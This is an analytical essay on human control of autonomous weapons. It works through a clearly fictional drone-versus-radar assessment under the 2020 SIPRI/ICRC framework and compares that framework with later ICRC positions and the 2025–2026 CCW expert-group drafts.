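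Boulanin and colleagues give three slightly different answers on whether the three types of measure always need to be combined. They first write that the measures "would need to be combined in all foreseeable scenarios". A few pages later, they describe all three as necessary "in most foreseeable circumstances". In their key findings, they write that all three "likely need to be combined in any scenario". The purpose of the controls does not explain the difference, since each passage concerns legal, ethical and operational needs together.

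The strictest wording in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* conflicts with its position that some weapons aimed at objects might not need a supervisor. The most consistent reading is a presumption in favour of all three types of control measure, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave one out.

Weak measures can easily satisfy this presumption. Almost every mission has a time limit, if only because of battery life, and most have a map boundary and an operator near a screen. Counting the types of measure is therefore not enough. The combination has to give users reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and let them exercise judgment and intent in the attack, and three weak measures may not meet either requirement.

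### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects

Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons aimed at people are likely to need stronger human–machine interaction in all circumstances, through either supervision or remote control. A fighter can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and a civilian can start or stop taking a direct part in the fighting. Fences and timers cannot respond to these changes. A remotely controlled weapon is no longer an AWS, so this requirement would exclude AWS from attacks on people where users choose remote control.

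Users of weapons aimed at objects might do without a supervisor in narrow cases, if the other controls make them sufficiently certain that no protected persons or objects are at risk. Many military objects have people in them, which limits this exception. A truck-mounted radar, unlike an incoming rocket, has a crew. The target profile may contain only a radio signal and the shape of a truck, but the strike will probably kill soldiers, and any who have surrendered or are already wounded are protected. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical concerns about attacking people could extend to people in or near a target object. An assessor should therefore ask who would be hurt, as well as what the sensors look for, before accepting that an attack needs no supervisor.

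### Testing the compensation rule

Boulanin and colleagues write that where one type of measure is inadequate or hard to implement, the others "may rise in prominence". For example, if users cannot control the environment where the weapon is used well, they need tighter limits on the weapon and closer supervision. If the weapon has to operate for a long time, it needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area of operation, fail-safes and better control of the environment.

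Replacing one measure with another works best when both do the same job. For example, a precise target profile prevents the weapon from striking civilian trucks by distinguishing them from targets, and a roadblock does so by keeping them away. In the exposure model, halving the rate at which look-alikes arrive has the same effect as halving the weapon's error rate.

Supervision is harder to replace, because only a person can respond to something that the planners did not foresee and the weapon cannot measure. A time limit can reduce the need for a supervisor but cannot replace one. For example, shortening a drone's patrol makes it less likely that medics will arrive to treat the wounded beside a radar while the drone is active, but it does not help anyone notice them if they do.

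In the model, if a supervisor vetoes four out of five wrongful matches, another measure would have to prevent the same share to make up for losing that supervisor. If the area starts empty, users could achieve this by cutting a six-hour patrol to 72 minutes or by finding a target profile with an error rate of 1% instead of 5%. Either change would make up only for the wrongful matches, whereas the supervisor might also have stopped a strike on a real radar with civilians beside it.

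Boulanin and colleagues write that in most situations a human supervisor cannot be the only safeguard, just as neither technical limits nor earlier decisions can replace judgment at the point of use. Emily Defina suggests in Grounded Curiosity that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems "at human speed" to make such judgment possible. Other measures would then not have to make up for a rushed veto, because the weapon would wait for its supervisor.

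The compensation rule requires the whole combination of measures to give users reasonable certainty, so assessors must be able to conclude that the weapon should not be used in a given setting. Otherwise, they could always list another measure as compensation for one that failed. The rule does not specify how weak a measure can become before users have to call off the attack.

### Measures that fail together

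A plan's safeguards may appear independent but all depend on the same equipment or information. An assessor can find these shared dependencies by asking, for each piece of equipment or source of information, which safeguards would stop working if it failed.

| Shared dependency | What fails with it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Veto, live video, remote switch-off, warnings passed on from guards | Timer, target profile, onboard fail-safes, roadblocks |
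| Satellite navigation | Area boundary, no-strike zones, return to base | Timer, target profile, veto |
| Information about the place | Evidence that the area is empty, no-strike list, traffic estimate, forecast of civilian harm | Target profile, veto by a supervisor with a live view |
| The weapon's camera | Recognition of the target, the supervisor's view of it | Timer, boundary, separate observers |
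| The crew's alertness | Veto, monitoring, response to a guard's report | Timer, boundary, target profile, roadblocks |

Combining safeguards gives less protection when they fail together. If live observation and the veto each fail on one mission in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail on one mission in a hundred. If every failure is caused by jamming that disables both, they fail together on one mission in ten. An enemy who chooses when to jam can also time the failures for when users most need both safeguards.

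A difficult place can also weaken all three types of measure at once. In a town, users cannot keep residents away, so under the compensation rule they need a better target profile and closer supervision. But the town also makes both less effective, because it contains more civilian signals that resemble the target's and its buildings block the supervisor's view of people.

### A fictional attack on truck-mounted radars

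Workshop participants in 2019 varied the surroundings, the target profile and the weapon's other features to see how the necessary controls changed. Boulanin and colleagues list these variables but do not give a worked case. In June 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published more detailed material, a collection of 43 fictional military scenarios on land, at sea and in the air (Puscas, 2026, *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*). *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes each mission and its targets, possible roles for an autonomous weapon, and conditions that can be favourable, adverse or uncertain.

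The compendium lists legal questions without answering them. It also leaves out specific weapons and national rules so that states can add their own, with a request that they identify any additions. The drone, numbers, trial evidence and results in the case below are invented. Only some features of the settings come from Persi Paoli and colleagues.

An army wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars mounted on trucks. It has a loitering drone with one small warhead, whose fragments are dangerous up to 50 metres away. The drone's software does not learn after activation. When the drone finds a match, it alerts its supervisor, circles for 30 seconds and then takes 10 seconds to strike, so the supervisor has 40 seconds to veto. A second drone films the surroundings for another member of the crew. Planners are considering four versions of the attack:

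- **(a)** The drone searches 25 km² of empty desert for one hour with a working link.
- **(b)** It searches 25 km² at the edge of a town for six hours with a working link.
- **(c)** It searches as in (b), but the enemy jams the link from the start.
- **(d)** It searches as in (a), but for ordinary military trucks instead of radars.

In versions (a) to (c), the target profile requires both a military radar signal and the image of a truck. In version (d), it requires the shape of one model of military truck and a warm engine.

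The exposure model also needs to account for look-alikes present at activation and for a supervisor's vetoes. If N look-alikes are already in the area at activation, the chance of at least one wrongful match is 1 − (1 − q)^N × exp(−aATq), where a is the arrival rate, A the area, T the time and q the error rate. If the supervisor vetoes a share v of wrongful matches, replacing q with q(1 − v) gives the chance that at least one gets past the supervisor.

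| Input or result | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 25 km² | 25 km² | 25 km² | 25 km² |
| Time | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Look-alikes at activation | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Arrivals per km² per hour | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Expected look-alikes in total | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Error rate | 2% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of a wrongful match | 0.1% | 40% | 40% | 22% |
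| Share the supervisor vetoes | 80% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Chance that one gets past the supervisor | 0.02% | 10% | 40% | 14% |

These figures leave out civilians near a real target, so the assessor has to consider them separately. In the tables that follow, "adequate" means that the evidence supports relying on the measure, "weak" that other measures must support it, and "fails" that users cannot rely on it. Boulanin and colleagues provide no such grades. An asterisk marks every row on which careful assessors could disagree.

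### Version (a): empty desert, one hour, working link

None of the UNIDIR scenarios takes place in a desert, but Persi Paoli and colleagues list desert operations as a mission type and mention long lines of sight and little cover. The invented valley has no houses and one dirt track.

| Measure | Setting | Evidence | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | Military radar signal and truck shape | 150 desert trials with civilian emitters, no wrong match | Trials cannot rule out an error rate just under 2% | Adequate |
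| Area and duration | 25 km², one hour | Log of the drone's settings, trials at the boundary | Boundary needs satellite navigation | Adequate |
| Effects | One warhead, fragments to 50 m | Damage tests on open ground | Radar crew will probably die | Adequate |
| Fail-safes | Return to base after 5 seconds without a link | 20 jamming trials, 20 returns | Enemy can end the mission with a jammer | Adequate |
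| Choice of place | No houses, one track, no barriers | Surveillance at the same hour on five days and just before launch | Herders may arrive on a day nobody observed | Adequate* |
| Monitoring | Second drone films the valley | Crew noticed 10 of 10 test vehicles within two minutes | Both drones use the same link | Adequate |
| Supervision | 40-second warning with a veto | Slowest 5% of responses took more than 15 seconds | Surrender or wounds are hard to see from above | Adequate* |

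This plan is defensible if the commander also judges the expected civilian harm acceptable in relation to the military advantage. The second drone shares the link, so the plan has less backup than it appears to. However, losing the link ends the attack instead of leaving it unsupervised.

Two assessors could disagree about whether five days of surveillance are enough. One may accept five days because the mission lasts only an hour, while the other may want a longer record because herders move with the seasons. They could also disagree about supervision, because the crew can easily spot an approaching vehicle in time but may not see that a soldier beside the radar has raised his hands.

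Version (a) also comes closest of the four to the narrow exception for weapons that need no supervisor. Without a veto, the chance of a wrongful match is 0.1%, and it would be 1% even if planners had underestimated the number of look-alikes tenfold. An assessor who considers only civilians might therefore accept an unsupervised attack, but one who also considers the radar's crew would want a supervisor, especially if ground troops are near enough for the crew to surrender to them.

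### Version (b): the edge of a town, six hours, working link

Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a harder version of this problem, set in the middle of a city. A mobile air-defence system moves between narrow streets, transmits only briefly and imitates civilian communication signals. Rooftop antennas and broadcasting equipment use overlapping frequencies, and tall buildings and haze interfere with cameras. The edge of the invented town has milder versions of these features.

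| Measure | Setting | Evidence | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | As in (a) | 30 trials near a town, one wrong match | Civilian signals overlap with the radar's | Weak |
| Area and duration | 25 km², six hours | Log of the drone's settings | Information about traffic and people ages | Weak |
| Effects | As in (a) | Damage tests on open ground only | Homes stand within 50 m of 30% of likely radar positions | Weak* |
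| Fail-safes | Return after 5 seconds without a link | 20 desert trials, 20 returns | Armed drone may cross the town on its way back | Adequate* |
| Choice of place | Residents remain, roads stay open | One week of traffic counts | Users cannot clear ground that the enemy holds | Fails |
| Monitoring | Second drone films the area | Crew missed 3 of 10 test vehicles | Trees and buildings hide people | Weak |
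| Supervision | 40-second warning with a veto, new crew every hour | Slowest 5% of responses took more than 35 seconds | Little time to look for people near the target | Weak* |

The army should not carry out this plan. It relies on supervision and a precise target profile to make up for the users' lack of control over the location, and both are less effective in the town.

The 10% chance that a wrongful match gets past the supervisor is also very uncertain. One wrong match in 30 trials is compatible with error rates from 1% to 15%. With the same share of vetoes, the chance would be about 2% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher. More trials would narrow this range, but the homes would still be close to the radar.

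The warhead might damage homes, and assessors could disagree about whether that damage would be excessive in relation to the value of destroying a radar, because no formula determines this. They could also disagree about how dangerous it is for an armed drone to fly back over the town. Some might consider the supervision adequate because even most of the slow responses arrived in time, while others might object that an operator can press the veto in time without having checked the whole surroundings.

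The radar's brief transmissions also give the commander a reason to shorten the 30-second delay, because the drone may lose the radar if it switches off while the drone is circling. Cutting the delay to 10 seconds would leave the supervisor only 20 seconds to respond, and slow responses would then often come too late. The shorter delay would make the drone more likely to hit its target, but it would weaken supervision, the measure that the plan depends on most.

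The army has better options. With a working link, it could operate the drone remotely and have a person decide on each strike. If the commander insists on an AWS, the crew could check that a 5 km² area of fields without homes contains no look-alikes, then restrict the drone to that area for one hour. With the same arrival and error rates, the chance of a wrongful match would fall from 40% to about 1%, even before any veto. The commander would have to accept that the drone might miss a radar hidden in the town.

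### Version (c): the edge of a town with the link jammed

The outcome of version (c) depends on a setting the users choose before launch. If they keep the setting from (b), the drone returns to base after five seconds without a link. The radar survives, but the danger to the town soon ends. The table assumes that the commander expects jamming and has set the drone to continue.

| Measure | Setting | Evidence | Weakness | Result |
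|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | As in (b) | As in (b) | Nobody can check a match | Weak |
| Area and duration | 25 km², six hours | Timer works without a link | Jamming may also affect satellite navigation | Weak* |
| Effects | As in (b) | As in (b) | Nobody can check for people near the target | Fails* |
| Fail-safes | Continue after losing the link | Drone kept searching in 20 of 20 jamming trials | Only the timer can end the search early enough to prevent a strike | Fails |
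| Choice of place | As in (b) | As in (b) | As in (b) | Fails |
| Monitoring | Second drone, also jammed | Video stopped in 18 of 20 trials | Crew receives little or no new information | Fails |
| Supervision | None | No command reached the drone in any trial | Users cannot stop a strike | Fails |

Jamming removes the veto, the live view and the means of passing on a warning together, so the assessor should count them as a single loss. The remaining measures are a timer, a target profile with an uncertain error rate, and a boundary that may fail. The chance of a wrongful strike rises to as much as 40%, and nobody would see whether a correctly matched target was close to a home.

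A shorter patrol would reduce the risk from look-alikes that arrive later, but not from the four already in the area at activation. Even if no others arrived, the drone would have about a 19% chance of wrongly matching at least one of them once it had examined all four. The simpler formula does not show this limit to the compensation rule.

Assessors might still disagree about some rows. If the drone has reliable navigation that does not need satellites, one assessor may see no reason to lower the grade for area and duration, while another may still object to the six hours. An assessor who thinks the warhead is small enough for any of the likely positions might grade effects "weak" instead of "fails". Neither change would make the plan acceptable, because the users would still have no way to respond to anyone who came near a target.

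The military argument for continuing deserves consideration. In a mountain scenario, Persi Paoli and colleagues include a variant in which interference blocks the data and communications link. In another variant, a supply convoy is about to enter terrain where only an autonomous system could still attack it. Such conditions explain why a commander might want an autonomous weapon, but they do not make its likely effects easier to foresee. If users cannot limit the effects of the only feasible attack as the law requires, they have to let the target go.

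### Version (d): the same desert, but ordinary military trucks

Version (d) keeps the valley, hour, warhead and working link from version (a) and changes only the target and its profile. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a supply convoy that mixes with civilian traffic. In an adverse variant, military cargo trucks resemble commercial freight vehicles, and clouds and poor light make them harder to track.

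| Measure | Setting | Evidence | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | One model of military truck with a warm engine | 40 trials with similar freight trucks, 20 wrong matches | Profile does not reveal who is using the truck or why | Fails |
| Area and duration | 25 km², one hour | As in (a) | As in (a) | Adequate |
| Effects | As in (a) | As in (a) | Cargo may explode or burn | Adequate* |
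| Fail-safes | As in (a) | As in (a) | They do not respond to a wrong match | Adequate |
| Choice of place | As in (a), with the track open | On average, one freight truck every two hours | Freight trucks look like the target | Weak* |
| Monitoring | As in (a) | Crew notices vehicles but cannot identify their cargo | Seeing a truck does not settle its status | Weak* |
| Supervision | 40-second warning with a veto | Supervisors vetoed 40% of wrong matches in trials | They see much the same image as the software | Weak* |

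The valley was practically empty in version (a), but it no longer counts as empty. A freight truck does not emit a military radar signal, so it was not a look-alike under the earlier target profile. Under the new profile, it is. Whether a place counts as empty therefore depends partly on the target profile, and an assessor cannot copy that finding from one mission to another.

This plan should not go ahead either. The chance of a wrongful match is more than 200 times as high as in version (a), because the assumed number of look-alikes is ten times as high and the assumed error rate is 25 times as high. The supervisor helps less because the camera shows a truck, which is also what the software detected. Forty seconds is plenty of time to look at the picture, but the supervisor can't tell from it whether the match is wrong.

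Assessors could disagree about four rows. An unknown cargo makes the effects harder to foresee, although few people live nearby. One assessor might consider one truck every two hours rare enough for a short mission, while another might consider it far too frequent because the weapon wrongly matches half of the trucks. A better camera on the second drone might show markings or passengers, and an assessor who had seen it work could give monitoring and supervision higher grades.

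Keeping the civilian trucks out would be a real remedy here under the compensation rule. If guards at both ends of the track stopped 95% of freight trucks, the chance of a wrongful match would fall from 22% to about 1% before any veto. But the attacking army could post those guards only if it controlled the track. The guards also wouldn't protect an enemy truck of the right model that was already in the valley, carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital.

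## Finding what the list omits by comparing it with later frameworks and draft rules

The seven rows that the assessor filled in for each version of the drone attack all came from the 2020 list. If that list omits something, every assessment based on it will too, however good the evidence in its rows. Comparing the list with later texts is an easy way to look for such gaps.

### Four later texts

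The ICRC published its position on AWS in May 2021, less than a year after the joint report. Until then, it had left open whether limits should take the form of law, policy or shared practice. The ICRC (2021) called for binding rules that would ban unpredictable AWS and AWS that target people, and restrict all others. The restrictions closely follow the three types of measure, and the ICRC cites the 2020 report as part of the work that informed them.

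In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik divided human control into five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering, a military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, corresponds roughly to the 2020 measures on weapon parameters, and context control to those on the environment of use. Awareness and predictability are closer to the results that the 2020 measures should produce, while accountability continues after the attack.

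The CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS) produced the other two texts. Its draft elements of December 2025 list five measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control, "inter alia", so the list is neither mandatory nor exhaustive. The chair circulated a first draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026, according to a transcript by the United Nations (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarizes the four measures in paragraph 36 of the July draft. Delegations rewrote parts of the text in the final week and adopted the result by consensus on 4 September. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) compares the adopted report with the chair's June draft and lists what was removed.

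The table's Kwik column gives the element that best fits each item. In the last column, "July" means the July draft and "cut" means a deletion reported by Hankyoreh 21.

| Item | 2020 report | ICRC, 2021 | Kwik, 2022 | December 2025 draft | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Yes | Yes, such as only objects military by nature | Weaponeering | Yes, only "military objects" | In July, without that restriction |
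| Duration and area | Yes | Yes | Context control | Yes | In July |
| Number of engagements | Only as munitions carried | As part of "scale" | Weaponeering | Yes | In July, then cut |
| Fail-safes | Yes | Not separately | Weaponeering | Yes, or timely deactivation | In July, as deactivation or neutralization |
| Keeping civilians away | Yes | Use only where none are present | Context control | A defined perimeter | In July, only limits on space |
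| Live supervision | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Yes | No element of its own | Not stated | Not among the July measures |
| Foreseeable effects | "Reasonable certainty" | Ban on unpredictable AWS | Predictability | Ban on use without foreseeable effects | In July, then cut |
| Traceable and explainable operation | No item | Explainable effects | Accountability | No | In July, then cut |
| No changes to mission parameters by the system | No item | Covered by the ban on unpredictable AWS | Predictability | Yes, for significant changes | In July, accounts of the final text differ |
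| Responsible chain of command | Discussed but not listed | No | Accountability | Yes | In July |
| Investigation after use | Only as a phase | No | Accountability | Yes | General measures on accountability |
| Ban on targeting people | No, but stronger supervision | Yes | No | No | Not in July |

### A cap on engagements

Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know how many munitions a weapon can deliver. Under the December draft, states would also limit how many engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Unlike the number of munitions, which describes the weapon's load, this limit determines how often it may strike before a person has to decide again.

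A drone with four missiles and a cap of one strike would have to stop after its first strike and wait for a new authorization. A fresh judgment is particularly useful then, because the first strike may have wounded people who are now protected from attack. A cap also limits how often an error can repeat. If one fault makes every target match wrong, the cap could prevent three of the four mistaken strikes.

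No single limit on the number of engagements would suit every weapon. A cap of five would leave a ship facing ten incoming missiles worse off, and because a gun may fire hundreds of rounds at one missile, users also have to define what counts as an engagement. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC nevertheless joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to restore the number of engagements, arguing that it gave concrete guidance about what "scale" meant. They did not succeed, according to Hankyoreh 21.

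### Settings that stay as users left them

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. The 2020 report describes such learning as a source of unpredictability, but its list has no separate check that the limits users set stay unchanged. A drone could pass every check before launch and then extend its own boundary because it has spare battery power.

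The word "significantly" could allow small changes that add up to a large one. If the drone's software may enlarge its search area by 5% at a time, ten steps turn 25 km² into about 41 km². The assessor should therefore measure any change from the settings that the users approved, not from the previous step. It is also unclear what counts as a change by the system. If planning software on a distant server sends the drone a new boundary and no person approves it, the clause applies only if the server is part of the weapon, which is unsettled because the meaning of "operating together" is disputed.

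Accounts differ on what happened to this clause in September. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions. But according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorized. This suggests that the paragraph still dealt with mission parameters at that point. Delegates continued working on the report that evening, so they may have removed the wording then or kept a milder version. The check is worth making either way. Testers can compare the settings before and after each trial, and the assessor can ask which people and programs can change them.

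### A responsible chain of command

The first measure in the December draft is a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations that apply to the weapon's effects. Boulanin and colleagues discuss the chain but do not list it. An assessor could therefore fill in every row for the drone without learning who has the authority to call off the attack.

By Iran's account, the operator who shot down Flight 752 fired without permission. Checking the missile's range or the radar's display would not have revealed that weakness. The assessor should ask who must approve a launch and what the crew does if it cannot reach that person. For the drone, the answer could be a list of posts with a deputy for each, tested in an exercise where the commander is suddenly unavailable.

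### Explaining a strike afterwards

Accountability, the last element in Kwik's framework, has no counterpart among the three types of measure. This gap is surprising because one of the 2020 report's ethical grounds for human control is that a person who uses lethal force should be able to answer for it. Boulanin and colleagues include a post-use phase in the weapon's life, but someone who checks only the weapon, the place and the supervision would have no reason to ask whether the drone records what its sensors detected before a strike.

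The ICRC position partly fills the gap. It would ban AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If users cannot explain why a weapon struck a particular person or object, the ICRC argues, others cannot hold anyone to account for a violation. Under the December draft, states would also set up internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents.

Accountability supports human control, even though it does not control a weapon during an attack. Recordings show how often the weapon errs in real use, which trials may have underestimated, and commanders who expect an investigation have more reason to choose the settings carefully. The assessor can ask for the log of a recent trial strike and check whether someone who was not there can work out from it why the weapon fired.

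### Predictability: deleted, restored and deleted again

An earlier version of the draft elements asked states to ensure that the effects of AWS were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. The December 2025 text omits this wording. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for the paragraph to be restored because it considered these characteristics essential to meaningful human control.

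Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft restored the wording by requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC welcomed in its August 2026 paper. But Hankyoreh 21 found none of the four terms in the adopted report.

According to the magazine, Russia, India and Israel objected in the final week that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that it was not asking for this. Pakistan had the stronger argument, since the drafts called only for adequate predictability.

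The group also dropped the December draft's prohibition on using AWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States thought the clause repeated another one requiring any use to comply with the law. Austria answered that the clause reflected existing law and that no delegation had questioned it in all the time it had been in the text.

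The clause required only what IHL requires in the circumstances, so Israel's argument is weaker against it than it would be against a demand for perfect foresight. The American objection is stronger, because a clause that restates the law adds no new duty. Such a clause can still help planners, who might not realize from a general instruction to obey the law that they need to forecast the weapon's effects.

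Part of this idea survives in the final report. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, when the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting, he mentioned a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is a weaker test than the 2020 report's reasonable certainty about effects in the place of use, because a commander may understand well how the drone recognizes radars but know little about what it will find in a particular valley.

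### Is live supervision still required?

Under the December draft, states should ensure that AWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Because of the "or", a weapon without a radio link meets this measure if it destroys itself after a set time.

Nothing else in the December draft expressly requires a person to watch the weapon while it operates. A human has to assess the legal obligations, but could do so before launch. Those responsible have to control the effects, but the draft mentions doing this through limits on targets, time, area and engagements, all of which users can set beforehand. The sections on training, understandable interfaces and automation bias make most sense if there is an operator, though they do not specify when one must be present.

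In version (c) of the drone attack, the link is jammed. Because of the "or", a drone that destroyed itself when its time ran out would satisfy the deactivation measure, even though nobody could stop a strike. The army would have to reject the plan on other grounds, such as the requirement that users adequately anticipate and control the effects. The general duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack also still applies, because the draft says any use must respect the rule of precautions.

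A practical reason for the looser wording is that requiring timely deactivation in every case would exclude weapons that armed forces already have, such as sensor-fused munitions. In the United Nations debate, Singapore opposed wording under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system", because an air defence crew may have only seconds to act. Israel likewise wanted the text to let people exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision.

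Even supporters of strong rules read the measures as requiring an ability to act. The ICRC told delegates that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. It said the measures on limits and deactivation used the word "can", so users had to be able to take these steps but did not have to take them every time. It still considered all the measures compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, a reading that would let a state choose among them according to the context. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options.

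Delegations also changed the name of the overall requirement from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful, and control means being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing the attack. Portugal insisted that control had to be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human control is only one kind of control an attack may need.

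The British argument is valid but limited. A timer is a control that works without anyone watching, but it cannot make the judgments that Pakistan describes, and the new word order makes it easier to count automatic checks as if they could make them. An assessor who wants to know whether someone can respond to unexpected events should keep the 2020 item on supervision, because neither the December draft nor the July measures replace it.

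### Controls on the place of attack

The 2020 list covers the environment of use more fully than the draft rules do. The December draft mentions a defined perimeter and the aim of reducing harm to civilians, but has no measures for exclusion zones, barriers, warnings or monitoring. It also lacks the ICRC's stricter limit of use to places without civilians. An assessor who relied on the December draft alone could approve a 25 km² perimeter without checking whether civilians live inside it.

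The draft deals better with changes made to a weapon between missions. It includes a clause for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, although Hankyoreh 21 reports that the final version omits it. The ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could turn many remote-controlled weapons into AWS. An assessment therefore needs to specify when it must be revisited. If the drone receives new recognition software after the trials, the assessor has to reassess the target profile row, and perhaps also whether the drone is an AWS.

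The December draft also calls for states to reduce unintended bias, including in data sets. An assessor using the 2020 list can include this under the target profile by asking which vehicles, places and seasons the training images covered.

### The ICRC's objections of August 2026

The ICRC supported the July draft as a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations, but thought two omissions significantly undermined it. The draft did not prohibit AWS that target people, which the ICRC thinks users could hardly employ without a significant risk of violating IHL. It also no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, whose status is less likely to change before a strike.

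The ICRC proposed wording for both. One clause would prohibit AWS triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words resemble the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The clause would cover a sentry gun that reacts to human shapes, but apparently not the radar-hunting drone, even though the drone endangers the radar's crew.

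The other clause would restrict the use of AWS to military objectives by nature. The ICRC cites the December draft as containing this restriction, but that draft used the less exact wording "military objects". A commander might argue that a civilian bus carrying soldiers is temporarily a military object, whereas "by nature" would exclude it.

Under the compensation rule, one measure on the 2020 list may make up for weakness in another, as when closer supervision offsets a weak target profile, but no measure can make up for breaching a prohibition. Anyone who accepts the ICRC's position should therefore check, before filling in the first row, whether the target profile represents people and whether the users can explain what will trigger the weapon. The assessment ends if the profile represents people or the users cannot explain the trigger.

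Others who wanted stricter rules also accepted the September text with regret. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone, but it still wanted to negotiate from what was left. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise describes the text as a sufficient foundation that does not fully reflect the progress states had made.

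### How much detail should the rules contain?

Boulanin and colleagues warn that fixing the criteria for human control in technical detail may be counterproductive, and the worked assessment gives some support to this. A treaty that required at least 30 seconds for a veto would rule out a ship's last defence against missiles, which may leave only 6 seconds but fires at objects that are military by nature. The drone at the edge of the town would meet the requirement with 40 seconds, although that plan was unacceptable for other reasons. Designers would also have an incentive to do no more than meet the threshold, and an enemy who knew the required delay could plan around it.

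Vague rules have drawbacks too. Inspectors cannot fault someone for lacking "context-appropriate" judgment unless someone has specified what the context requires. The draft measures were already general. In the United Nations debate, the ICRC reminded delegates that the measures set no maximum area or time. The dispute over traceability suggests that vagueness can also make a safeguard easier to remove, since objectors said nobody knew what the term meant.

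States have agreed on numerical limits before, as in the treaty banning cluster munitions. But that treaty covers a narrow class of weapon, while AWS range from mines to ship defences.

A workable compromise is for the rules to specify what armed forces must measure and what evidence they must provide, but let the required figures vary by weapon and mission. A rule could require armed forces to measure how long their operators need to veto an attack, and to show that the weapon allows more time than that. The required time would differ between a ship and a drone, but an inspector could check the comparison in both cases. The same approach works for the cap on engagements if users must set one before launch and record their reasons. Much of this detail could go into the technical standards on testing and verification that the ICRC suggested in 2021 as a complement to binding rules, since states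 can revise a standard more easily than a treaty. Outsiders would still have trouble checking compliance, because armed forces keep many of these figures secret.

The expert group will have more time to work on such questions. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's Seventh Review Conference gave it a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 but left open whether the instrument will be binding, Jurist reports. States including the United States and Russia had blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that outcome.

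## Judgments the checklist leaves to the assessor

Under any instrument that states agree on, two careful assessors could fill in every row of the 2020 list the same way and still disagree about whether to use the drone. They may differ on how much certainty they require, what human control is for, whether a machine may select people as targets, and whose evidence to trust.

### How certain is "reasonable certainty"?

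Boulanin and colleagues want users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects, but they don't specify a probability, duration or area. They consider complete predictability technically impossible, so the standard must be lower. Later texts do little to make it more precise. In SIPRI's 2021 legal study, Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac say that people must be able to "reliably foresee" whether a weapon's effects would break the law. The ICRC expects users to ensure that every possible strike complies with IHL, but they only have to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable".

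A rule could allow a mission only if the chance that a wrongful match gets past the supervisor is below 1%. The drone's one-hour patrol over empty desert would pass, since its chance is 0.02%, while its six-hour patrol at the edge of the town would fail, at 10%. Planners would know the limit in advance, an investigator could check their arithmetic, and a commander under pressure could not gradually come to accept 5%.

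A limit on how often a drone may mistake a freight truck for a military one is compatible with Boulanin and colleagues' view that nobody can fix proportionality in numbers, because the error rate is a factual matter that trials and traffic counts can help estimate.

Deciding what the number should measure is harder. Under the 1% rule, a plan with a 0.5% chance of hitting a bus carrying 40 people would pass, while a plan with a 2% chance of hitting a truck carrying only its driver would fail. Yet if a hit kills everyone on board, the first plan has ten times the expected deaths, 0.2 against 0.02. A limit on expected deaths would correct this, but the acceptable number would depend on what the attack achieves, so the assessor would again have to weigh deaths against military gain, a comparison nobody can express in numbers.

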